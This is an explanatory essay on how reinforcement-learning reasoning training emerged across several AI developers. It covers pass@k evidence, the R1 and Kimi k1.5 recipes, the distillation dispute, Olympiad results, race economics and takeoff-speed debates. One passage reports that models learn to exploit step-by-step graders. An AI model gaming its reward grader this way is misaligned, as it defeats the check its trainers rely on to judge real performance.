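A language model gives some probability to every possible text, so with unlimited attempts a base model would eventually write any correct answer. If that counted as having the ability, no training could create a new one. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and test whether a model succeeds within 128 to 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number to run. A model with a one-in-a-million success rate would need about 693,000 attempts for an even chance of at least one success, and it would be odd to say that it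 can already solve the problem.

Success at large k is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the model may be unable to tell which of its 1,024 answers is correct. Someone who can't check the answers can't benefit from the ability until training makes it reliable.

Failures are just as easy to overinterpret. If a model fails n times in a row, we can be 95 percent confident only that its true success rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

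| Attempts, all failed | The true success rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 256 | 1.2% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% |
| 8,192 | 0.037% |

Cai and colleagues report that their trained models solved 226 of the 538 problems that the base models had failed to solve in 256 attempts. The base models probably had low but nonzero success rates on some of those problems, and might have solved them in another 256 attempts. The net change is more reliable. The number of unsolved problems fell by only 188, to 350, because the trained models failed to solve 38 problems that the base models had solved. The same caution applies to claims that training destroyed an ability, because a trained model that fails 256 times may still succeed in the next few hundred attempts.

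Repeated failure across many similar problems is stronger evidence. If a model fails 128 times on each of 100 puzzles, its average success rate is probably below 0.023 percent. This makes Sun and colleagues' Manufactoria experiment persuasive, since their model went from failing all 128 attempts to solving nearly every puzzle. The base model may have been able to write the individual programming steps, but it hardly ever combined them into a working program, so for practical purposes the trained model had a new ability.

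### From small models to the frontier

These experiments mostly used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, many from the Qwen family, and fairly short training runs. One of the programming models that Yue and colleagues tested was trained for 832 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. Yue and colleagues suggest that much longer training, or training in which the model acts and sees the results over many turns, might produce abilities that the training they tested did not. The leading developers can afford both, but outsiders can't compare those developers' models before and after the training.

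The loss of coverage may be smaller in larger models. The second ProRL model, with 1.5 billion parameters, lost about 7 percent of the questions its starting model could solve. A 14-billion-parameter Nvidia model in Wu and colleagues' comparison lost about 1 percent. The two models were trained differently, so size may not be the reason.

Meta reported that pass@16, the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, rose during Muse Spark's training. That doesn't settle the question for frontier models either, because the base models in Yue and colleagues' study often needed more than 16 attempts to overtake the trained models. A rise at 16 attempts could therefore come from new abilities or from ones the model already had.

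The claim that the base model limits what training can achieve is more plausible for weak models. Wu and colleagues think it unlikely that this kind of training could bring out advanced reasoning in GPT-2, a weak model from 2019. A stronger base model makes more correct attempts for the training to reward, so the same method can produce a much larger jump once base models are good enough.

Developers can also raise the limit from one generation of models to the next. DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the outputs of an earlier version of R1, so solutions that reinforcement learning had made common in one model became part of the starting point for another. A developer that repeats this could keep improving its models for several generations, even if each round of reinforcement learning only brings out what the base model can already do.

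## How did several developers arrive at reasoning training within months of each other?

Developers arrived at reasoning training within months of each other because they could build on the same published research, and because OpenAI's o1 showed them that the method worked. OpenAI kept its recipe secret, so the others had to work out their own. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI published very similar recipes in the same week of January 2025.

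### The order of release

The table uses the dates on which developers announced each model.

| Date | Developer | Model | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-preview and o1-mini | 0 |
| 16 November 2024 | Moonshot AI | k0-math | 65 |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | 69 |
| 28 November 2024 | Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | 77 |
| 19 December 2024 | Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 98 |
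| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek | R1 | 130 |
| 20 January 2025 | Moonshot AI | Kimi k1.5 | 130 |
| 17 February 2025 | xAI | Grok 3 (Think) | 158 |
| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 165 |

Six developers released reasoning models within five and a half months of OpenAI's o1-preview, and none had released a comparable model before it. Rivals had needed almost a year to pass GPT-4, but they matched o1-preview on some tests in about ten weeks. Alibaba's QwQ, with only 32 billion parameters, scored 50.0 percent on the AIME mathematics contest in the comparison published with *DeepSeek-R1*, while OpenAI had reported 44.6 percent for o1-preview.

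The followers also presented their models as answers to o1. DeepSeek (2024) advertised R1-Lite-Preview as having "o1-preview-level performance" on two mathematics tests.

We can't tell from release dates when each developer started work, and most developers said little about their methods. xAI said it had used reinforcement learning to refine Grok 3's chain of thought, and Alibaba published almost nothing about how it trained the QwQ preview. Only DeepSeek and Moonshot described their training in enough detail for a close comparison.

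### Earlier research

Most of the ingredients were public before o1. In March 2022, Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner. Their model wrote out its reasoning on each problem, and they fine-tuned it on the attempts that reached the right answer, then repeated the process. When the model failed a problem, they gave it the answer as a hint and had it write reasoning that led there. A 6-billion-parameter model trained this way did about as well on a test of common sense as a model 30 times larger that was trained to answer directly. Like R1's training, STaR uses the final answer to evaluate a chain of thought. But STaR trains the model only on successful attempts, while GRPO, DeepSeek's algorithm, also makes failed attempts less likely.

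Other researchers studied whether to grade a model's final answer or each step of its working. In November 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two approaches led to similar accuracy on school word problems, but grading the steps led to fewer correct answers with faulty reasoning behind them. In May 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found a clearer advantage for grading steps. They trained one grader on 800,000 human judgements of individual steps and another on final answers alone. Each grader then picked the best of up to 1,860 solutions to each problem. The step grader picked a correct solution for 78.2 percent of the problems, and the other grader did so for 72.4 percent.

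DeepSeek introduced GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1, in its paper on DeepSeekMath, a 7-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning raised that model's score on the MATH benchmark from 46.8 to 51.7 percent. A trained grader supplied the rewards, and scoring every step worked better than scoring only the final answer. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek replaced the grader with automatic checks, used a far larger base model and let the responses grow much longer.

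Google was already studying inference compute. In May 2024, it described a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro specialized for mathematics, which scored 80.6 percent on MATH with one attempt and 91.1 percent when a grader chose among 256 attempts. That August, Charlie Snell and colleagues at Berkeley and Google DeepMind reported that a small model with extra inference compute could outperform one 14 times larger on problems the small model could already solve some of the time.

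These studies gave every developer a good starting point, but they didn't point clearly to the training method that DeepSeek and Moonshot ended up using. Several of the studies favoured grading individual steps or choosing among many attempts, and DeepSeek's R1 relies on neither.

Rivals also had about ten months' notice that OpenAI might be close to something like o1. In November 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI had a project called Q* that could solve some school-level mathematics problems, though Reuters could not verify this. In July 2024, it reported that OpenAI had renamed the project Strawberry, and one of its anonymous sources compared the method to STaR. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, a podcast page, identifies o1 as Strawberry. It also describes combining language models with the kind of reinforcement learning behind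 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a "holy grail" for many leading laboratories, so competitors already wanted something like o1.

### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

In its launch post for o1, OpenAI said it had trained the model with large-scale reinforcement learning on its chain of thought. Charts in the post showed accuracy rising with both training and inference compute. The post also included o1-preview's full chains of thought on several problems. Readers could see that the model wrote one long text in which it tried ideas, noticed mistakes and changed its approach.

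OpenAI did not disclose the algorithm, the training problems, the model's size or how it scored attempts. It also hid the raw chains of thought from users, who saw only a model-written summary. It gave several reasons for hiding them, including competitive advantage.

A rival could therefore learn from the post that the approach worked, and roughly what a successful chain of thought looked like. Knowing this removed much of the risk that an expensive project would fail. But the post left open whether OpenAI graded each step or used a separate search procedure to explore possible solutions. DeepSeek tried both before dropping them, which suggests that it didn't know OpenAI's training method.

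### The R1 and Kimi k1.5 recipes

DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages:

1. It fine-tuned V3's base model on thousands of readable long solutions, because R1-Zero's answers were often hard to read and mixed languages.
2. It applied reinforcement learning much as it had for R1-Zero, with an added reward for keeping to one language. This reward slightly lowered performance.
3. It had the resulting model attempt many problems and kept about 600,000 correct, readable answers. It added about 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned the base model again from the start on the whole set.
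4. It applied reinforcement learning once more, with automatic checks for reasoning problems and trained graders for helpfulness and harmlessness.

Du, Gao and colleagues (2025) describe a similar start in *Kimi k1.5*. They fine-tuned their model on a small set of long solutions that included planning, checking and backtracking, then applied reinforcement learning.

The central calculation is almost the same in both recipes. R1's GRPO and Moonshot's algorithm both subtract the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, but only GRPO then divides the result by the standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, Moonshot's algorithm gives each correct one +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. GRPO has the same 3-to-1 ratio, and Khatri and colleagues' experiments suggest that leaving out the division hardly affects performance. Both algorithms also penalize large changes to the model.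 Moonshot derived its version from mirror descent, a general optimization method in which each update is meant to raise the reward while keeping the model close to its previous version.

The recipes differ more in their details.

| | R1 | Kimi k1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics answers | Fixed rules for most of the reinforcement learning | A trained model that reasons in writing before it decides whether two answers match |
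| Answer length | No penalty for length | Penalty for long answers, introduced gradually |
| Choice of problems | Problems with checkable answers | Easier problems first, then more of those the model often fails |
| Input | Text | Text and images |
| Separate network to estimate expected reward | None | None |
| Grader for individual steps | Tried and dropped | Not used |
| Tree search | Tried and dropped | Not used |

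Moonshot's length penalty compares attempts at the same problem:

length score = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

If the shortest attempt has 2,000 tokens and the longest has 10,000, an attempt with 4,000 tokens gets a length score of 0.25 and the longest gets −0.5. A correct attempt has its length score added to its reward. A wrong attempt can lose reward for being long but can't gain any for being short, because otherwise the model could increase its reward by giving up early. Moonshot left the length penalty out at first because it slowed early training.

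Moonshot allowed answers of up to 128,000 tokens, so it also had to prevent a few very long ones from delaying the rest. It limited how much of an answer the model could write in one training iteration, then saved unfinished answers and continued them in the next. To discourage guessing, it removed multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, along with any problem that a model could answer correctly within eight tries without writing out its reasoning.

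DeepSeek and Moonshot had different reasons for leaving out the network that estimates expected reward. DeepSeek wanted to save computation, while Moonshot thought such a network might discourage mistakes that the model could learn from. If a model takes a wrong step halfway through a problem, an accurate estimate of its chances falls, so training penalizes that step. But the model may then notice the error and recover, which Moonshot wanted it to learn to do. Rewarding the whole attempt for its correct answer encourages every step in it, including the recovery.

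*DeepSeek-R1* also explains why DeepSeek dropped the other two techniques. Grading individual steps requires deciding what counts as a step and whether it is correct, and both are hard in general reasoning. Models also learn to exploit such a grader, the problem that had led DeepSeek to choose automatic checks. Tree search, which had worked well for AlphaGo, explores many possible continuations and uses a second network to judge which are promising. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game has moves. When DeepSeek limited how many continuations to explore, the model could get stuck on poor solutions, and the second network proved hard to train. DeepSeek cautioned that its failures don't mean either method is unworkable.

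The models had similar training recipes and similar results. R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME 2024, k1.5 scored 77.5 percent, and the December version of o1 scored 79.2 percent, according to the developers' own figures.

DeepSeek and Moonshot published their reports at almost the same time, so neither could have copied the other's finished report, but their choices may not have been fully independent. Moonshot could have read about GRPO's group average in the DeepSeekMath paper, and both teams had seen o1's chains of thought. Both teams also rejected techniques that much of the earlier research had recommended, which is better evidence that they learned similar lessons from their own work.

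### Independent discovery or following a lead?

In January 2025, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, congratulated DeepSeek in a post on X and said its paper showed that it had independently found some of the core ideas OpenAI had found on the way to o1. His statement carries some weight because OpenAI had little to gain by calling a competitor's work independent, although it also let him remind readers that OpenAI had got there first. Chen credited DeepSeek with only some of the core ideas, and OpenAI hasn't published the rest.

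Flood Sung, a researcher on k1.5, gave a more detailed account on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. He wrote that a colleague had found more than a year earlier that small models became much better at arithmetic after training on very long worked calculations. Moonshot had not made this a priority, largely because long answers were expensive, but changed its mind after o1 came out. The team studied public talks by OpenAI researchers for clues and decided to let the model explore within its own chain of thought instead of imposing a fixed search procedure on it.

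By Sung's account, Moonshot had discovered part of the idea itself but acted on it because of o1. This seems to me the most useful evidence, because it separates having an idea from being willing to spend money on it. Sung was describing his own team's work, but he had no obvious reason to exaggerate o1's influence.

*DeepSeek-R1* also credits OpenAI with being the first to improve performance by lengthening the chain of thought, and treats o1's performance as the standard that earlier open research had failed to reach. DeepSeek was well prepared to respond. It had published GRPO months before, and it already had the software and a strong base model when it began the full-sized R1-Zero and R1 runs. According to Daya Guo, one of its researchers, those runs began only after V3's release in late December 2024 and took about two to three weeks.

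Without o1, some of these developers would probably still have built reasoning models. DeepSeek had the algorithm, and Google was already experimenting with inference compute. But they would probably have built them further apart in time, since each would have had to decide on its own that long answers were worth the extra compute. OpenAI's lead therefore explains the timing better than it explains the details of the methods.

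### The distillation dispute

DeepSeek may also have moved quickly by training on outputs from OpenAI's models, a practice called distillation. On 29 January 2025, nine days after R1's release, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was reviewing signs that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models", according to Axios' *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output* (2025). OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' outputs to train competing models. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. O'Brien and Chan (2025) noted in *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?* that neither OpenAI nor Sacks had disclosed any specific evidence.

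The accusation was technically plausible, because distillation works very well. In one DeepSeek experiment, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47.0 percent on AIME after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Another copy, fine-tuned on data from R1's training pipeline, scored 72.6 percent. But OpenAI hid o1's raw chains of thought, so a rival couldn't simply collect them from ChatGPT and train on them.

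In the peer-reviewed version of its paper, published in *Nature* in September 2025, and in its exchanges with the reviewers, DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models doesn’t provide all the answers* reports that DeepSeek acknowledged that the web pages used to train the base model could have included text generated by OpenAI's or other models. DeepSeek also said that the base model's data ended in July 2024, before anyone had released an advanced reasoning model. If that is right, the data could have included answers from GPT-4 but not from o1.

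R1-Zero is the best evidence against distillation as the main explanation. DeepSeek did not fine-tune it on worked solutions before starting reinforcement learning, so its large gain on AIME can't have come from imitating examples during fine-tuning. Text from OpenAI's models could still have made the base model a better starting point. It could also have entered R1 through the thousands of solutions used in its first stage of training, although DeepSeek says it produced those with its own models and human editors. Outsiders can't inspect the data to check.

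Two outside researchers found DeepSeek's answer fairly convincing. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Huan Sun of Ohio State University calls the rebuttal as convincing as one could expect from any publication. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, says he can't be completely sure, but that other laboratories' replications suggest DeepSeek's recipe works well enough without OpenAI's examples. Those replications show that the method works, but they are weaker evidence about what DeepSeek did, and many started from base models that may also have been trained on AI-written text.

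It is well documented that R1's base model may have learned from AI-written web pages, and that reinforcement learning then improved it greatly. The claim that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs remains an allegation. Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work* reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, attributed DeepSeek's success more simply to adding new ideas to other people's published work.

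### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental reasoning model had reached a gold-medal score on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later for an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think. The contest gives the world's best secondary-school students six problems over two days, with four and a half hours each day, and most answers have to be full proofs. Each model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the minimum for gold.

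Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary language and kept to the students' time limits. A year earlier, Google DeepMind had reached the silver-medal standard with systems that relied on Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. People had to translate the problems into Lean, and some problems took the systems up to three days. When Google switched to ordinary language in 2025, its approach became much closer to OpenAI's.

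The contest itself explains much of the match in scores and dates. Both companies used the same contest, so they were bound to announce their results at about the same time. Each problem is worth 7 points, so any model that fully solves five and gets nothing on the sixth scores 35. Both companies' models missed Problem 6, which the students also found the hardest. This still leaves unexplained why both companies reached this level in the same year.

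OpenAI and Google DeepMind described broadly similar methods, but neither published full details, so little is known about how closely the methods matched. OpenAI's Alexander Wei credited advances in general-purpose reinforcement learning and in the use of inference compute. Google DeepMind said it used new reinforcement learning techniques on multi-step reasoning and proof problems, and that its model explored several lines of thought in parallel. Google also gave its model a collection of good solutions and some general advice on Olympiad problems.

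The missing detail matters because a proof has no single answer for a program to check. DeepSeek published one solution that November with DeepSeekMath-V2, which also reached the gold-medal standard on the 2025 problems. DeepSeek trained one model to grade proofs, then rewarded another for proofs that received good grades. It trained a third model to check whether the grader's criticisms were justified. OpenAI or Google may have done something similar or found another way.

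The results also differ in how well outsiders could verify them. The Olympiad's coordinators graded Google's proofs. OpenAI hired three former medallists to grade its proofs, then published the proofs so that others could check them.

With help, publicly available models weren't far behind. MathArena, an independent testing project, found that the best public model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, earned only about 13 of the 42 points on the same problems. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang then had that model repeatedly check and revise its own proofs, and reported that it solved five of the six problems. They designed their procedure after the contest, so their test was less demanding than OpenAI's or Google's. Still, their result suggests that by mid-2025 an existing reasoning model could reach this level with the right procedure, which makes it less surprising that two companies reached it at the same time.

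A comparable case followed in February 2026, when eleven mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten problems from their own unpublished research, and kept the answers encrypted for about a week. Google DeepMind reported that its research agent Aletheia had solved six, according to most of the experts it consulted. OpenAI first thought that an unreleased model had probably solved six, then withdrew one after finding a mistake. The two lists shared only three problems. The companies had reached a similar level at the same time, but their systems had different strengths, as you would expect if they had separately developed the same general approach.

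## Why do competitors pursue the same promising technique at once?

Competitors pursue the same technique at once because they draw on the same knowledge and learn at the same time that it works. Each also often expects to gain more from sharing a big success than from having a smaller one to itself. Economic models suggest that this leads too many competitors to pursue the most attractive technique, although some duplication is worthwhile. Competition also reduces how long the leader stays ahead, but it didn't prevent o1 from jumping ahead initially.

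### Multiple discovery

*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that several people made independently at about the same time. In two of the examples, quoted by Kelly (2010), five inventors had claims to the steamboat and at least six to the electric railway. Ogburn and Thomas asked whether the electric railway wasn't inevitable once railways and electric motors existed. They concluded that an invention doesn't depend on any one inventor if its preconditions are in place.

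Robert Merton, a sociologist of science, used the term "multiples" for discoveries that several people make independently. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) found that scientists, historians, lawyers and anthropologists, among others, had repeatedly noticed them. He argued that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators turn their attention to the problem. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his stronger claim from 1961 that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, so only discoveries made once need a special explanation.

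Frequent multiples show that several people were capable of a discovery, but not that it was bound to happen. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton argued in 1979 that chance alone could produce many multiples. Suppose many people work on each problem, each with a small chance of solving it, so that the average problem gets one solver. The number of solvers then follows a Poisson distribution, in which 37 percent of problems have no solver, 37 percent have one and 26 percent have two or more. About two in five of the discoveries made would be multiples, yet people would miss more than a third of the possible discoveries.

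Reasoning training needs hard problems whose answers a program can check, a base model that sometimes solves them, and enough cheap computing power to sample millions of attempts. By 2024 several developers had much stronger base models than the one used in STaR.

These prerequisites explain why the technique worked in the mid-2020s and not ten years earlier, but they built up over years, so they don't explain why six developers released reasoning models within six months. Explaining that timing requires causes that affected every developer at once.

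### What brings rivals together

The most important reason is probably proof that the technique can work. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) cites an estimate, from a history of the transistor, that by the end of 1947 perhaps twenty-five organizations could have made one just from knowing that it was possible.

News that a rival has made a technique work can make a trial worthwhile for developers that had held back. Suppose the technique would be worth 100 to a developer, a trial costs 20, and a trial succeeds half the time if the technique works at all. A developer that sees only a 20 percent chance that the technique works expects 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10 from a trial, which is less than the cost, so it doesn't run one. Once a rival shows that the technique works, the expected value rises to 50, ignoring any part of the value that the rival has already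 captured. Every developer that had held back for this reason now wants to start, and they all get the news on the same day. Moonshot AI fits this pattern well. According to one of its researchers, it had set aside an early finding about long reasoning until o1 came out.

Publication gives rivals a common starting point. Dasgupta and Maskin point out that technology relies partly on pure science, which often comes from universities, and that even a patent reveals what it protects. Any developer could read about DeepSeek's GRPO algorithm seven months before o1 was released. But publication alone rarely determines when rivals act. STaR had been public for two and a half years when o1 came out.

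Dasgupta and Maskin list staff changing employers as another way that knowledge spreads between firms. These staff know things that papers leave out, such as which approaches failed. Noam Brown, one of the researchers behind o1, joined OpenAI from Meta in 2023, after building poker programs that played much better when they could search ahead before acting. It's much less clear that staff then took the methods behind o1 to OpenAI's rivals. Moonshot's researcher credited public talks, though a company would have little reason to disclose that it had also learned from a rival's former staff.

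Developers can use shared benchmarks to see what counts as progress and how far behind they are. OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot all reported scores on the same AIME mathematics contest, so anyone could immediately see that DeepSeek and Moonshot had caught up with OpenAI. Problems with checkable answers are convenient for both benchmarks and training, so reasoning training was likely to raise scores on tests that developers were already watching. This probably encouraged developers to converge on the technique, but the effect is hard to separate from that of o1's release.

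More developers can follow up on a promising technique when a first trial takes little compute. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took less than 4 percent as much compute as its pre-training, so a company that already had a strong base model could try the technique with little additional compute.

Some good techniques are harder to test. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, distinguishes improvements that help at any scale from those that help only with a lot of compute, and argues that the largest improvements have mostly been of the second kind. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, is an example. In 2019 researchers tested it mainly on small models, for which memory wasn't a major concern, so its benefits became clear only as models grew. The experiments by Josephson's team at the University of Chicago's XLab used a small model and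 didn't cover reinforcement learning, but the distinction helps explain which techniques many teams pursue at once. Many teams can confirm an improvement that shows up in a small model, while only a few can afford the huge training runs needed to find one that doesn't.

Fear of falling behind can also draw developers to a technique, but the evidence in AI is mostly circumstantial. DeepSeek advertised its first reasoning model by comparing it with o1-preview. The Covid-19 pandemic offers a parallel. In *Crises and the Direction of Innovation*, Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2020) argue that the high value of a vaccine or treatment attracted more innovators, and that the extra competition shifted effort toward projects that were less promising but quicker to finish. They estimated the size of this effect with a model because they couldn't observe the value of each potential invention, so the result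 depends partly on the model's assumptions.

### Too many firms in one race

Economists first studied races for a single prize. In the standard patent-race model, which goes back to Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), discovery comes at a random time and the first firm to succeed takes everything.

The table simplifies this to a single round. The prize is worth 100, and each firm pays 20 for an attempt that succeeds half the time, independently of the others. If several firms succeed, they share the prize.

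| Firms in the race | Chance that at least one succeeds | Expected prize per firm | Expected value added by the last firm | Total value after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| 2 | 75% | 37.5 | 25 | 35 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 29.2 | 12.5 | 27.5 |
| 4 | 93.8% | 23.4 | 6.3 | 13.8 |
| 5 | 96.9% | 19.4 | 3.1 | −3.1 |

Total value is highest with two firms, but four enter. The fourth expects to win 23.4, more than its cost of 20, but it adds only 6.3 to the total and takes the rest from its rivals' expected winnings. A fifth firm would lose money, so it stays out.

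Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, likewise found that competition in research can produce more innovation than is best for society. The models are less consistent about risk. Dasgupta and Stiglitz found that research may be too fast and too cautious, whereas Dasgupta and Maskin argue that competition makes it too fast and too risky. It is therefore safer to conclude that rivals rush than to conclude anything about how much risk they take.

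### Choosing between techniques

AI developers also have to allocate limited researchers and chips. Suppose two developers can each work on technique A, worth 100, or technique B, worth 60. Each attempt again succeeds half the time, and if both developers succeed with the same technique, they share its value. The table shows how much one developer can expect to gain, leaving out the cost of the attempt because it is the same for either technique.

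| Developer's choice | Rival works on A | Rival works on B |
|---|---|---|
| Work on A | 37.5 | 50 |
| Work on B | 30 | 22.5 |

If the rival works on A, a developer that also chooses A has a 25 percent chance of being the only one to succeed and getting 100, and a 25 percent chance of sharing the prize and getting 50. Its expected payoff is 37.5, compared with 30 if it works on B alone. A is also the better choice if the rival works on B, so both developers choose A.

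If both developers pursue A, together they can expect 75. If they split up, they can expect a total of 80, with 50 from A and 30 from B. The second developer on A adds only 25 to the expected total from that technique, but it can expect to receive 37.5. The other 12.5 comes from its rival, and it has no reason to take that loss into account.

*On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) shows that competition can put too many researchers on "hot" problems, those with a high expected return for the effort, and too few on the rest. A problem can be hot because its solution is valuable or because it's easy to solve. In their basic model, the best possible allocation of researchers would create up to about 20 percent more value than competition does. They think the loss could be much larger when researchers can move on to new problems. Patents don't fix this because they reward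 whoever solves a problem but don't give anyone ownership of an unsolved one.

In *The direction of innovation*, Bryan and Lemus (2017) present a model in which firms race toward discoveries that are easy but less valuable. Firms also choose some difficult inventions because they can keep more of the value for themselves. To correct these choices, policy would have to account for inventions that firms could have made but didn't, which ordinary patents and prizes don't do.

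A fear of falling behind makes crowding more likely. Suppose B is worth 80 instead of 60. If its rival works on A, the developer can now expect 40 from B and 37.5 from A, so it prefers B. But suppose it would also lose 20 of its existing business if only the rival got A. That would happen half the time if the developer worked on B and a quarter of the time if it worked on A, which lowers the expected values to 30 for B and 32.5 for A. The developer therefore joins its rival on A.

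### When duplication is worthwhile

A second attempt is most useful when the first will probably fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a second developer working on A adds 100 × p × (1 − p) to the total, while working on B would add p times the value of B. Having both developers work on A is better overall if B is worth less than 100 × (1 − p), but competitors both choose A whenever B is worth less than 100 × (1 − p/2).

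| Chance that each attempt succeeds | Doubling up on A is best overall if B is worth less than | Competitors both choose A if B is worth less than |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 95 |
| 50% | 50 | 75 |
| 90% | 10 | 55 |

Competitors make nearly the right choice when success is unlikely, but when it's almost certain, they duplicate each other's work even if they would be far more useful elsewhere. Extra attempts at reasoning training would have been most valuable before o1, when it was unclear whether the technique would work at scale. But most rivals committed to it afterwards, when each was more likely to succeed but an extra success added less.

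Duplication is also more useful when teams try different versions of a technique. Suppose A has two possible recipes, exactly one of which works, and nobody knows which. Two teams that try different recipes are certain to find the right one, for a total of 100. They could expect 80 if they split between A and B, and only 50 if both tried the same recipe for A.

Dasgupta and Maskin argue that competitors' approaches tend to be too similar. A team that tries something more unusual makes it less likely that both teams succeed or both fail. In the shared-prize example, however, the team pays the whole extra cost while half of the gain goes to its rival. If the change adds 5 to the total and costs 3, it is worthwhile overall, but the team gets back only 2.5, so it doesn't make the change.

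The answer can also change if there is time for a second round. In an example from Hopenhayn and Squintani, one problem is worth 3 and another 1. One researcher working alone solves a problem with probability 3/8, and two working on the same problem solve it with probability 1/2. With a single round, the expected total is 1.5 whether both work on the better problem or they split up. With two rounds, splitting up at first gives about 2.55 and doubling up gives 2.50, since researchers who split up can both work on the better problem in the second round if it remains unsolved. Competitors still double up from the start, because each expects 1.25 by joining the other and only about 0.90 by starting on the lesser problem.

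Bryan and Lemus assume instead that researchers can switch problems at no cost and don't duplicate each other's efforts. Hopenhayn and Squintani point out that under these assumptions, the best plan is for everyone to work on the most valuable problem until someone solves it, then move on to the next.

These models probably exaggerate the waste in AI, because a second success can also be valuable. R1 provided a published recipe and showed that the approach worked on another developer's base model. Reasoning training also improved each developer's own products, so the first company to use it didn't capture all the gains. The loss from duplicated work is harder to judge, since nobody knows what the followers would have built if they had ignored o1.

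### Does a crowd make progress smoother?

If rivals quickly pursue every promising technique, it should be hard for any of them to get far ahead. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes a related argument about AI as a whole. He argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so before anyone builds a very powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that already changes the world. The essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that, on this view, most impressive inventions should have slightly less impressive predecessors. Such predecessors are more likely if many people are trying, because someone then has a reason to build each intermediate version.

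The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is fairly consistent with this explanation. The lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leading model held first place for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Before that, GPT-4 had led for about a year. The next-longest lead, held by o1, lasted just over three months.

The steps between successive leaders have also become smaller. The top score rose by roughly 36 points over the period, or about 2 points per change of lead. But more frequent releases would produce smaller steps even if competition had no effect on underlying progress. If the best achievable score rises steadily by 14 points a year, one annual release produces a step of 14 points, while seven evenly spaced releases produce steps of 2. The figures also track models rather than companies, so some changes of lead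 may be a developer replacing its own model. The short stays at the top are good evidence that rivals remain close, but weaker evidence that competition made the trend smooth.

The strongest counterexample is o1, which was about a year ahead of the older trend even though several well-funded rivals wanted to build something similar. Competition limited how long OpenAI kept its lead, but it didn't prevent the jump. Still, a weaker version came first, as Christiano would expect: o1-mini had scored within the old trend's range three months earlier.

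Progress can be less smooth when developers all work on one technique than when the same number work on different ones. Suppose four developers find four different techniques, one per quarter, each worth 3 points, and immediately copy each other. The best score rises by 3 points a quarter. If all four instead work on a single technique worth 12 points, the score stays flat until one of them succeeds, then rises by 12 at once. Extra developers would probably make that jump come sooner without making it smaller.

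Josephson quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that leading AI companies regularly find improvements equivalent to multiplying their compute, often by about 1.2, sometimes by 2 and occasionally by 10. A steady supply of small improvements would produce a smooth trend, but reasoning training was one of the rare large ones, equivalent to an estimated 10 times as much compute.

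### Thresholds and secrecy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects much more abrupt change than Christiano, replied to the essay in a published discussion (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He accepts that almost every invention has predecessors, but denies that a predecessor with 95 percent of the technology must have a similar share of the effect. For example, an hour before the first nuclear reactor became critical, there was a reactor that was almost critical.

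A chain reaction shows how much a small difference can matter. If each neutron leads to 0.99 new ones on average, 1,000 neutrons will dwindle to practically none after 1,000 generations. If that average is 2 percent higher, at 1.01, there will be about 21 million. Yudkowsky also points to AlphaGo, which broke the trend in how well computers played Go even though, in his view, it contained little that was new.

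Christiano considers nuclear weapons the biggest exception to a pattern that otherwise has a great track record. He also argues that technology tends to improve steadily on whatever people are trying to improve, and that people will try to make AI useful. If he's right, the ECI is a test that favours his view, because it leans toward tasks developers have worked hard on. Skills nobody is targeting could still appear suddenly.

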